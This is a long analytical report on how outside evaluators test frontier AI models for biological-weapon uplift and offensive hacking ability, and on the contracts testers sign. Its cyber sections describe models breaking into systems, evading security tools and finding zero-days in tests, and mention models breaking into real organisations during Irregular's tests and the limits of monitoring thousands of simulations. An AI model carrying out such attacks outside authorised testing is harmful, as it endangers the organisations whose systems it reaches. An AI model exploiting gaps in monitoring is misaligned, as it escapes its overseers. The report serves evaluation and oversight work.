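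CAISI's tests of GPT-5.5 support the same conclusion. OpenAI gave the agency a version that refused fewer requests, and CAISI examined whether it could help biology experts in scenarios relevant to national security. CAISI found no sign of a broad increase in ability over the helpful-only version of GPT-5, released the previous year. Yet SecureBio had just recorded its highest virology score to date. The two organisations measured different things, so both results may be right, but a record benchmark score evidently does not have to mean a comparable increase in danger.

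SecureBio cautions in *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* that ABC-Bench covers only a few of the steps towards a dangerous pathogen and leaves out many technical and logistical barriers. It says the results "do not indicate that AI has definitively lowered the threshold for bioweapon development". SecureBio and RAND have also studied the messages between novices and models during a laboratory trial in 2025. According to Homeland Security News Wire, the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so bad advice as well as a lack of tacit knowledge held the novices back.

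## Contractors measure help with laboratory work, 2024 to 2026

Question tests become less useful as models improve, because a low score is reassuring but a high one is hard to interpret. Anthropic had run into this problem by May 2025, when its system card for Claude Opus 4 called SecureBio's virology test saturated. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had already beaten the experts' average, so the test could no longer help to show that a new model was safe. Other developers had the same problem. Ho and Berg calculated that question tests made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological tests, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

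A trial with people also tests whether they can use a model's advice. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, but both groups did well on every task. The company took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be a smaller barrier than many had suggested. The pilot was too small and its procedures too easy to establish this, and Anthropic helped fund a larger study.

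### The firms and their jobs

Anthropic divided the biological testing of Claude Opus 4 among several outside firms. The table also includes Active Site, which ran the larger laboratory study.

| Organisation | Work |
|---|---|
| Deloitte | Graded the plans in Anthropic's trial with people, questioned the models for three days, and wrote 33 questions about biological weapons |
| Signature Science | Helped Deloitte and SecureBio to develop long virology tasks for AI agents |
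| Faculty.ai | Helped to develop tasks in computational biology |
| SepalAI and Mercor | Supplied the participants for Anthropic's trial |
| Active Site | Ran a laboratory trial with 153 novices |

Deloitte had taken over Gryphon Scientific, which had earlier helped to build two of the tests in OpenAI's April 2025 report on its o3 model, according to Reed, McCaslin and Righetti's *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). Two rival developers were therefore relying partly on the same consultancy, and anything its specialists overlooked could have affected both.

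Active Site, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, did its work with grant funding and published its own paper, whereas Anthropic published the results of Deloitte's grading in its system card.

### The planning trial for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's safety policy required a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) once a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. Most of Anthropic's tests were designed to rule out this ability, so a high score did not prove that a model had it.

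In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte marked the plans on the key steps of the process. Average scores were 25 per cent for the control group, 42 per cent for people with Claude Sonnet 4, and 63 per cent for people with Opus 4.

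Anthropic divided each group's average score by the control group's to get an uplift ratio, which was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Sonnet 3.7 had scored 1.53 under Deloitte's updated marking scheme. Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and one of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to rule out that it had reached the threshold.

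That was sensible, because a trial this small cannot distinguish 2.53 from 2.8. Anthropic gave margins of 13 points on both the control and the Opus 4 averages but did not explain what the margins were. If they are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.8 to 3.6.

Other results also worried Anthropic. When Deloitte's specialists questioned Opus 4, they noted substantially increased risk in some parts of the process. On the two long virology tasks, Opus 4 scored 83 and 72 per cent. A score below 50 per cent would have ruled out the model having crossed the threshold, and a score above 80 per cent would have suggested that it had. The results of Deloitte's written questions were more reassuring. Opus 4 beat the experts on 17 of the 33, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7 and well short of Anthropic's benchmark of 27. Anthropic gave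 this result little weight because people had marked the answers by hand, which made the scores unreliable. The same concern applies to the planning trial, which Deloitte also marked.

Anthropic released Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards as a precaution and Sonnet 4 without them. The ratio of 2.53 compares marks for written plans, not the chances of a successful attack, and every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure. Anthropic called such trials "substantially weaker proxies" for the real world, where an attacker also needs materials, practical skill and persistence.

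Few other developers were running trials of this kind. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven companies and lists only Anthropic as having run one. OpenAI had run its trial with Gryphon in 2023 or early 2024, and Ho and Berg mention one for Meta's Llama 3, so the comparison probably covers only newer models.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the trial that Active Site had run the previous summer. The participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers.

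Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring a quantity of RNA. Together the tasks represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but Active Site used only non-pathogenic materials and kept the tasks separate so that nobody practised making anything dangerous. Staff gave safety training but no scientific instructions, so participants had to work out their own methods and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

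Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered their main measure, the share of people who completed all three middle tasks, from cell culture to virus production. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

A difference of one person is very weak evidence of any effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them, and outside forecasters had expected 12 and 27 per cent. The DNA and virus tasks were much harder than expected, although cell culture was easier. Because so few participants succeeded, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The models may have cut the success rate by about three quarters,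 multiplied it by about two and a half, or had any effect in between. If the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting it.

The individual tasks are more informative, because many more people completed some of them. In cell culture, 69 per cent of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80 and 63 per cent, and the difference was significant. This result is still weak evidence by itself, because Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately without correcting for multiple comparisons.

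They then combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95 per cent chance that the true ratio lies in that range. If 20 novices in 100 could do a task with the internet alone, the best estimate is that 28 could do it with AI, but the number might be as low as 15 or as high as 52. Under the model, the chance that AI helped at all was about 85 per cent.

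The null result and the estimate of 1.42 are compatible, because a modest improvement on each task could easily fail to show up in a count of four successes against five. The estimate deserves less trust, however, because Hong and colleagues devised the combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished. It does agree with how far people got before they stopped. The researchers split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of those steps a larger share of the group with models had completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a person who gets further in a task adds to the count at several steps.

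The trial was better at setting an upper limit. Access to mid-2025 models probably made novices no more than about 2.6 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. This limit is useful because benchmark scores from the same period would have allowed much more alarming guesses. But Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as the worst case, because models and people's skill at using them were both improving.

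Records of participants' activity suggest why the models helped so little. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often proposed wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task. People with models ordered their first materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Two fifths of the people with models never uploaded a photograph to one. Using a model more did not predict success in cell culture, so underuse alone does not explain why the models helped so little.

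The trial is hard to apply directly to an attacker, whose situation would differ. Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to find. But the participants had only eight weeks, could not study outside the sessions and had no reason to be as determined as someone planning an attack.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include AI developers, funded the study along with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Staff from six developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, helped design or run the study. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had one seat on the advisory board that authorised publication, although Hong and colleagues said that funders had no authority over the design. A developer might well prefer a null result, but the blind assessment and advance registration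 make it hard for such a preference to have affected the main figure. The paper also discusses at length signs that the models did help.

### CB-1 and CB-2

Under a policy adopted in February 2026, Anthropic gives less weight to whether a model passes or fails a fixed test and more to an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological danger. A model reaches CB-1, which is similar to the old ASL-3 threshold, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the very rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to develop a new one.

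Anthropic already treats several of its models as having reached CB-1, so it gives them safeguards. Another trial with novices is unlikely to change that decision unless it shows that the safeguards are unnecessary. Trials have therefore moved towards people with more training. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, lists expert questioning, work with CAISI, and a trial on virology protocols for the company's more advanced threshold. For Mythos Preview, in April, Anthropic reported automated tests, expert questioning, and two trials with people, one on virology protocols and one on planning a biological catastrophe.

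The participants in the Mythos Preview trials were biologists with PhD-level training but no expertise in weapons, according to *CB Threat Models*, another online summary of the card. In the catastrophe trial, none of them wrote a plan that the expert graders thought could credibly work and had relied heavily on the model's help. The specialists who questioned the model found that it made plans needlessly complicated and could not reliably tell a workable approach from an unworkable one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not reached CB-2.

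No benchmark in use could have supplied these judgements about quality. They also depend on the threshold the graders set, and a later model came closer to it. Anthropic (2026) released that model in June as Fable 5, for general use, and Mythos 5, with fewer restrictions. It again decided that the model had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", according to a copy of the card, *Claude Fable 5*. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

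The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's threshold for new weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" well-resourced attackers, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The new wording sets a higher bar, so a trial that finds large uplift among biologists, which might have been enough before, no longer shows that a model has crossed the threshold. Graders have to decide whether the model could have done the expert's part of the work.

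Anthropic's remaining uncertainty is mostly about how much its models help skilled people. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model than Mythos 5, would give limited uplift to attackers who could not otherwise develop a weapon, but it was unsure how much the model might speed up people who already have expertise. The Active Site trial provides no evidence on that question because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

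### What the critics could not check

Ho and Berg thought Anthropic published more about its biological tests than any other developer, but they could not work out what the planning trial had measured. Anthropic did not publish Deloitte's marking scheme or explain where its limits came from. The control group scored 25 per cent, so to reach the limit of five times that score, the other group would have to average 125 per cent, which is impossible if the maximum is 100. Anthropic's alternative limit was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the groups' scores, the other group would have to average 105 per cent.

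Ho and Berg added that developers have some incentive to test weakly or report too little, because a worrying result brings extra safety work. They would put more trust in outside testers such as SecureBio and RAND. Hiring Deloitte to mark the plans partly addresses this problem, since Anthropic's staff did not decide the scores. But Anthropic chose the limits, interpreted the results and decided what to publish.

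Reed and colleagues compared developers' disclosures more systematically by checking the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a published standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. Its criteria include stating how many questions a test has, who marked it and how human experts did. At least one of the three reports met 16 of 23 criteria in full or in part, but no report came close to that for any single test. Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's at most 5 of 19. OpenAI's met 8 of 22 for a set of long questions that Gryphon had helped to write.

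Deloitte's 33 questions were one of their examples. Anthropic disclosed the number of questions and the score that would cause concern, but no sample question, so readers could not tell whether the test required planning or only the recall of facts. In another example, OpenAI used an easier, single-answer version of SecureBio's virology test, on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent. On the harder version, SecureBio found that o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent, an improvement that a reader of OpenAI's o3 report would have missed. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommended method, which came out after that report.

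STREAM did not cover trials with people, so Reed and colleagues did not assess the planning trial. They examined only three reports, all from companies that disclosed more than most. They sent their assessments to the three developers' safety teams and considered any disagreements before finalizing them.

The usual defence of secrecy is that details could help an attacker. Anthropic said that some of its limits and results were too sensitive to publish, and that it shared its complete assessment with its outside testing partners. Reed and colleagues accepted that withholding details was sometimes necessary. They suggested blacking out the dangerous part of a sample question, as OpenAI had done in its trial with Gryphon, or having a third party confirm publicly that the hidden details were sound. The risk of helping an attacker is a good reason to withhold Deloitte's marking scheme but not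 the highest possible score, because, as Ho and Berg pointed out, knowing that number would help nobody build a weapon.

Ho and Berg's other main complaint was that no developer had tested physical laboratory work properly. Anthropic had already put money into longer studies of practical skill, and the Active Site trial addressed part of the complaint eight months later. Ho and Berg had expected such trials to be open to dispute. A trial overestimates uplift if its tasks are too simple or if the organisers supply equipment that an attacker would struggle to get, and it underestimates uplift if it is too short.

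The criticism had shifted by September 2026. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on LessWrong, agreed with Anthropic that its newest model probably had not reached CB-2. But the reviewers objected that the decision was based on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom had assessed help with chemical weapons. They also thought one automated test might have underestimated the model, because the human experts had two to ten times as many resources for the task. Anthropic had given outsiders an early version to review for other dangers but had not disclosed any outside assessment of the chemical and biological ones. With so few experts, one or two different opinions might have changed the verdict, so it would have been useful for a second team to review the same unpublished evidence.

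### Trials take months and models take weeks

Active Site's participants started work on 26 June 2025, and the paper appeared almost eight months later, on 18 February 2026. Participants gained access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it ended.

Anthropic now releases models much faster than a trial on Active Site's schedule can report. It published five system cards in under 14 weeks in 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 came out on 28 May, cards for Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 followed in June and July, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September. A laboratory trial that began on the day of the Opus 4.8 release and kept to Active Site's schedule would report in January 2027.

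A planning trial is quicker. It takes participants two days, so a developer can fit one in before an important launch. But it measures less, and the developer still has to find qualified people and graders. When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026, all the biological results in the model's card came from automated tests.

Developers can sometimes reuse evidence from trials of an earlier model. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond Mythos Preview, so the trials with Mythos Preview gave some indication of the most that Opus 4.8 could do. Developers cannot do this for a model that is more capable than all its predecessors, and those models need trials most.

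Ho and Berg suggested running laboratory studies at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, instead of for every model. Anthropic would publish about seven system cards between studies at its summer 2026 pace. The studies would still be worth running because they could show how well the automated tests predict what people achieve in a laboratory, helping developers interpret later models' scores with more confidence.

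Until such results exist, a developer can add safeguards before it has proof of danger, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. The safeguards may also block legitimate questions from scientists. A trial that reports months later can help the developer decide whether to relax the safeguards. If a developer waits for the trial before adding them, the public will use the model without them in the meantime.

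## Irregular's business and its hacking tests, 2023 to mid-2026

Irregular has built a business on hacking tests and has run them on models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. These tests take place entirely on computers, usually without human participants, and an evaluator can repeat one thousands of times in a few days. They can therefore keep up with new models far better than biology trials can.

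### From Pattern Labs to Irregular

Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular in 2023 as Pattern Labs. Lahav had been an AI researcher at IBM, and Nevo had managed projects at Google Research, including models that detect wildfires. They met through competitive debating, according to Calcalist's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits*. According to *Partnering with Irregular*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Lahav predicted in an early meeting with the firm that AI would soon get past the security software on ordinary computers on its own, then showed an agent doing so in a test environment.

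Sequoia put $30 million into the first funding round. A few weeks later it invested again, alongside Redpoint Ventures and several smaller investors, in a round of about $50 million. The company, by then called Irregular, announced the combined $80 million in September 2025. Its investors valued it at $450 million, according to a CNBC report cited in Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. A year later, Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital were leading a new round, not yet closed, at a valuation of $1.5 billion, according to Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026).

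Irregular has said less about its income. In 2025, *Introducing Frontier AI Security* claimed only "millions in annual revenue". Reports of the company's headcount vary. Calcalist counted 25 employees in September 2025. In August 2026, Globes gave about 35, citing the data company PitchBook, while The Indian Express gave roughly 45. Nevo said in September that there were 50. Irregular was growing quickly, so PitchBook's number may have been old.

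OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government were customers by September 2025. A year later, in Globes' *Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm*, Nevo said that Google and OpenAI "have become our clients", although he and Lahav had already told Calcalist that OpenAI was paying them. Besides running tests, Irregular offers a software platform for measuring models' hacking ability, which it says several leading developers use. It also designs defences. For example, it wrote a paper with Anthropic on confidential inference, a way of running a model so that even the operator of the computers cannot read the data being processed.

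Irregular and RAND co-wrote a paper on how to prevent the theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A thief could run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, so poor security can undo the safeguards that evaluators such as SecureBio test.

### Three sets of hacking tests

Early hacking tests used multiple-choice questions. Evaluators then borrowed tasks from capture-the-flag competitions, which were harder but often unrealistic, according to Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*. Irregular now uses three task sets of its own, which it describes in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

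Each Atomic Challenge tests one skill. In network attack simulation, the model has to navigate a simulated network with equipment such as firewalls and file servers. In vulnerability research and exploitation, it looks for a flaw in a program and writes code to exploit it. Evasion tasks test whether it can avoid detection by security software.

CyScenarioBench links such tasks into long operations. The model has to make a plan, carry information from one stage to the next and recover when something fails. A model that does well on separate tasks may still lose track of an operation with many stages.

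FrontierCyber uses current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. The evaluators give the model a goal they can check, but do not tell it how to reach that goal. The model may have to discover a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. These tasks are closest to what a real attacker faces, but a failure is hard to interpret because there may have been nothing to find.

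The Indian Express reported that in a typical test, Irregular tells the model that it is in a safe environment and should do whatever is necessary to reach its goal. Some goals are impossible, and the model is then scored on the techniques it tries. This can show how a model goes about an attack it cannot complete.

### How SOLVE scores difficulty

A count of solved tasks means little unless people know how hard the tasks were. Competition organisers usually either label a task "easy" or "hard" themselves or judge its difficulty by how many teams solve it. Organisers may label the same task differently, and competitions are expensive to hold and attract different teams each time.

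SOLVE (Scoring Obstacle Levels in Vulnerabilities and Exploits) is a structured way to rate a task's difficulty. An evaluator who knows the solution gives four scores from 0 to 10, for how hard it is to understand the code, to find the flaw and to exploit it, and for how much specialist knowledge the task requires. A formula combines them into an overall score close to the highest of the four. A newcomer to security research could solve a task that scores below 4. A score of 4 to 6.9 calls for an experienced researcher, and 7 to 8.9 for an expert. Only top researchers could be expected to solve a task that scores 9 or more.

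Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* states that the aim is to be able to say that a model consistently solves tasks at level 3, struggles at level 5 and cannot solve level 7. According to Sequoia Capital, Anthropic and the UK government both use the SOLVE framework, and Anthropic used it in assessing Claude 4.

An extended version, SOLVE+, scores whole operations. It covers finding and exploiting flaws and adds four further abilities: reconnaissance (gathering information about the target), staying hidden, deceiving people, and planning. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* gives the formula for a single step:

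step score = ln(e^a + e^b + … − (n − 1))

Here a, b and so on are the scores for the abilities the step requires, n is the number of those abilities, e is about 2.718, and ln is the natural logarithm, which reverses the exponential. Subtracting n − 1 ensures that an ability with a score of zero adds nothing.

Suppose an exercise simulates a small library's computers and hides a line of text in the loan records. An evaluator might score it like this:

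| Step | Ability scores | Step score |
|---|---|---|
| Work out which computer holds the loan records | Reconnaissance 2 | 2.0 |
| Find a flaw in the catalogue program unnoticed | Finding flaws 5, staying hidden 3 | 5.1 |
| Use the flaw to read the hidden text, again unnoticed | Exploiting flaws 4, staying hidden 3 | 4.3 |

For the second step, e^5 is about 148.4 and e^3 is about 20.1. Adding them and subtracting 1 gives 167.5, whose natural logarithm is 5.1. Having to stay hidden makes the step only slightly harder, because each extra point on the scale stands for a much larger increase in difficulty than the point before.

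The same formula combines the three steps into 5.5. The evaluator then scores the whole operation for planning and adds a fifth of that score to the 5.5. A planning score of 2 adds 0.4, for a total of 5.9. The ordinary average of the three steps is 3.8, which would suggest that a newcomer could do the exercise, but a newcomer would get stuck at the second step.

The formula also makes long operations score higher than any of their parts. Ten steps that each score 3, all within a newcomer's ability, combine to 5.3 before planning is counted. This makes some sense, because someone who succeeds at each step nine times in ten will complete all ten only about a third of the time. Irregular applied SOLVE+ to a ten-step public exercise based on the methods of a Russian espionage group. The hardest step scored 3.4, but the whole exercise scored 5.4. Irregular sensibly reports the step scores next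 to the total, which alone could suggest that the exercise contained a difficult technical problem.

### Does SOLVE measure difficulty?

To check the original framework, Irregular scored 16 tasks from DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian competition in which 1,424 teams solved at least one task. It compared the scores with the competition's results using R², the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line relationship with another accounts for. SOLVE scores accounted for 83 per cent of the variation in how many teams solved a task and 72 per cent of the variation in how quickly the first team solved it, both on logarithmic scales. Each of these two competition measures accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in the other, so no scoring system could have been expected to do much better.

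This evidence is encouraging but limited. Irregular chose the tasks and scored them itself after the competition, and did not say whether the scorers already knew the results. With only 16 tasks, a few generous or harsh judgements could change the percentages noticeably. Irregular acknowledged that different experts may score the same task differently and that nobody had yet tried the system on a large scale.

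The comparison also concerned difficulty for people, and a task that is hard for them may be easy for a model. Long code tires a human reader, for example, but a model can process it in seconds. Irregular accepts that difficulty for people and difficulty for models may diverge as models improve.

SOLVE can only score tasks whose solution the evaluator knows, which excludes undiscovered flaws. FrontierCyber uses predicted difficulty instead, but the predictions do not match the results well. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 per cent of the tasks labelled Easy, 15 per cent of the Medium ones and 17 per cent of the Hard ones. GPT-6 Astra also did better on Hard tasks than on Medium ones. Either the labels are wrong for these models or the groups contain different kinds of task. In both cases, solving Hard challenges is weaker evidence of a model's skill than it appears to be.

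### From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

Irregular tested GPT-5's hacking ability at OpenAI's request in 2025 and found it better than earlier models at planning several steps ahead and carrying them out. But GPT-5 sometimes identified the right approach and then dropped it, either as unlikely to work or in favor of a simpler idea that led nowhere. Irregular concluded that the model was not yet "a dependable offensive security tool". It gave no scores in its own post and referred readers to four pages of OpenAI's system card.

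OpenAI had also cited Irregular's tests in its system cards for o3 and o4-mini. Google DeepMind researchers used Irregular's platform for a paper on AI's emerging ability to carry out cyberattacks. Sequoia's list of system cards includes GPT-4, but Irregular's own list does not. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the year Lahav and Nevo founded Irregular, so Sequoia may have meant a later version.

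On the hardest Atomic tasks, leading models scored almost nothing until mid-2025 and about 60 per cent by late autumn, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. Irregular attributed the rise to better reasoning, better training data and better software around the models. The next table gives average success rates for three OpenAI models. The figures for GPT-5.2-Codex come from Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, and the others from its assessment of Astra.

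| Model | Finding and exploiting flaws | Network attack | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 80% | 79% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85% | 94% | 51% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 52% |

Irregular may have changed some tasks between the two assessments, but the pattern is clear. Two of the three columns have reached their maximum and can no longer show progress, while the evasion score has hardly changed. An attacker who can break in but not stay hidden is less dangerous to an organisation that watches its network closely, but many organisations don't watch theirs closely. Astra failed every attempt at two of the 22 Atomic tasks. Both must have been evasion tasks, because it succeeded on every attempt in the other two categories.

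The difference is larger in the longer operations. On CyScenarioBench, Sol succeeded in 27 per cent of attempts on average and Astra in 59 per cent. Astra completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once, which is more relevant than the average for an attacker who can try repeatedly without getting caught. The average is more relevant for an attacker who gets only one chance.

On FrontierCyber, Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges and Astra solved 86. Astra's successful attempts would also have cost much less than Sol's if both models had the same price per unit of text. Neither solved any challenges in the top group, called Elite. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported an earlier result for Sol, 19 successes in 197 challenges, but on a different set of challenges. Astra's 38 per cent is almost four times Sol's earlier 10 per cent, but only about two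 and a half times Sol's result on the same challenges.

Astra also found several zero-days that Sol had missed, in products including a widely used database system and an up-to-date mobile device. It found another in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off one of the browser's main protections, so an attacker would need a second flaw to take over an ordinary copy. Irregular is reporting the flaws to those responsible for the products and has withheld the technical details. It concluded that Astra "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems", although the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

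Outsiders can check little of this because Irregular keeps its tasks private. The zero-days are a partial exception, because the software's makers will show that the model found real flaws when they confirm and repair them. Such confirmation is worth waiting for, since Irregular's posts also advertise its services. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that another Irregular post, about the 2026 break-ins, contained "a lot of marketing spin".

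Irregular also tests models other than its customers' newest ones. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* covers a large model that Irregular ran on its own computers, without needing access from the developer. The model did best on the Atomic tasks. Anyone who runs such a model controls its settings, so results like these can be useful to the public even if no developer acts on them.

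### Thousands of simulations in two or three days

Before a release, Irregular runs at least thousands of simulations. It normally tests both the model due for launch and an older one for comparison, and often others too, with different settings for different kinds of attacker. The usual turnaround is 48 to 72 hours, according to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, though The Indian Express reported that tests take days or weeks, depending on the model.

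The short deadline leaves people little time to review the results themselves. Suppose a release involves 3,000 simulations and a specialist needs ten minutes to skim the record of each one. Skimming them all would take 500 hours, or about seven people working without a break for three days. Ten minutes is optimistic, because a long simulation can run to hundreds of turns. Irregular says that reading by hand is still necessary but that no team can rely on it alone.

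Software is a poor substitute so far. Ordinary monitoring tools look for signs of hacking, which a model in a hacking test shows constantly because it has been told to hack. A tool would need information about the design of each test to distinguish an expected attack from a worrying one. Irregular gave this explanation after models had broken into real organisations during its tests, so it also helps the company defend itself, but the technical problem is real.

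A few thousand runs can also miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 simulations, there is only about a 26 per cent chance that it will do so in 3,000. Once the public starts using the model, the same behaviour could appear every day. More runs would help, but only if somebody had time to find the dangerous one among them.

A developer can give the evaluator more time by granting access earlier, though the evaluator might then test a different version from the one the public gets. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, which was generous by comparison. The developer controls the deadline, and an extra week would probably improve a hacking assessment more than another thousand simulations.

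### What venture backing changes

Venture capital funds expect many of their investments to fail and need a few to grow many times over. If Irregular's revenue in 2025 was, for illustration, $5 million, its investors valued it at 90 times its annual revenue. Those investors would not be satisfied with a small firm that tests a handful of models well every year.

Testing for developers is unlikely to produce that much growth by itself, because only a few companies train frontier models. Sequoia expects businesses that use AI to be the larger market, and writes that the team's efforts today "will protect the enterprises of tomorrow". On this plan, Irregular learns early what models can do through its work for OpenAI and Anthropic, and can use that knowledge to build security products for everyone else. More customers would make Irregular less dependent on developers, but would also give managers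 a reason to move their best people from testing to products that they can sell thousands of times.

For now, losing a single developer could cost Irregular a large share of its income. The developers would also have trouble replacing Irregular, which CNBC described as one of a small number of organisations able to run advanced hacking tests on AI models. Nevo told Globes that no customer had left after the break-ins and that the relationships had become stronger. Customers may have stayed because they trust Irregular or because they have few alternatives.

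Selling defences creates a more specific conflict of interest. After a test, Irregular recommends safeguards, and Nevo says that the company now helps to train models to be safer. People who have watched a model attack a network for days are well placed to advise on stopping it. But a company that sells protection can profit from an alarming result, and one that has helped to build a safeguard has a reason to test it less thoroughly. SecureBio faces the second conflict too, because it tests safeguards that it has helped to build. A developer could largely avoid that conflict by having somebody else test any safeguard that Irregular helped to build.

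Irregular's report on Astra does not show whether these pressures affect the company's findings. In the report, Irregular praised OpenAI's commitment to testing and security and also warned that the model could endanger real systems. The warning was unlikely to upset the customer, because OpenAI itself classed Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. A better test would be a case in which Irregular publicly reported a danger that a developer had denied.

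The best argument for venture backing is that this work is expensive. People who can find unknown flaws in widely used software can earn high salaries elsewhere, and Irregular also has to build simulated networks and maintain them as models improve. If each employee costs $400,000 a year in total, $80 million would support 50 people for four years. Irregular doubled its staff in about a year, which few charities could do at that cost. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the non-profit Palisade Research, which studies AI's hacking abilities, told The Indian Express that companies such as Irregular were needed, though he also wanted better safeguards for testers.

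Money for such skills can also come from sources other than investors. CNBC's short list of capable testers also included METR, a non-profit, and Apollo Research, a public benefit corporation, meaning a company legally required to pursue a public purpose as well as profit. The UK's AI Security Institute runs demanding hacking tests with public money. Deloitte is a commercial tester too, but it has many other lines of business, so it could lose a developer's contract without much harm.

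Investors' money is most useful for engineering, such as building realistic networks and hiring quickly. It is less suitable for funding the final judgement on whether a model is too dangerous to release, because investors gain when Irregular keeps its customers and sells them defences. Governments could fund a team to check a sample of Irregular's simulations and scores, at far less cost than building a second company of the same size.

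## The terms outside testers accept

The contract between an outside tester and a developer largely determines what the public learns from the test. These contracts are usually private, but on 19 November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its own in an appendix to a post describing its three forms of outside assessment. OpenAI called the excerpts "illustrative", so a particular tester may have signed different terms.

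The excerpts probably come from more than one agreement. Two call the outside party the "Supplier" and treat it as a firm that performs services for OpenAI. Another refers to a "Researcher" and gives the tester more freedom. OpenAI did not explain who signs which version, and perhaps no single tester has agreed to all of these terms.

### OpenAI's clauses

A Supplier must keep secret nearly everything it learns about OpenAI's business, products and research, and may use that information only for the work OpenAI hired it to do. This duty does not cover information that is already public, that the Supplier can show it already had, or that it lawfully received from someone else. A firm that wrote its virology questions years before the contract could therefore keep using them elsewhere.

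Confidential information also includes much of what the tester creates. It covers an unreleased model's outputs, so a tester may not quote a worrying answer or publish a score based on such answers. It also covers the "Supplier Work Product", presumably the data, analysis and reports that the tester prepares under the contract. The contract's own terms are confidential too, so a tester may need permission to tell readers what it has agreed to.

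OpenAI gives that permission at least sometimes. METR (2026), which measures what AI agents can do, opened its report on GPT-5.6 Sol with a note on its independence. It said it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR put the same note on its report about an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

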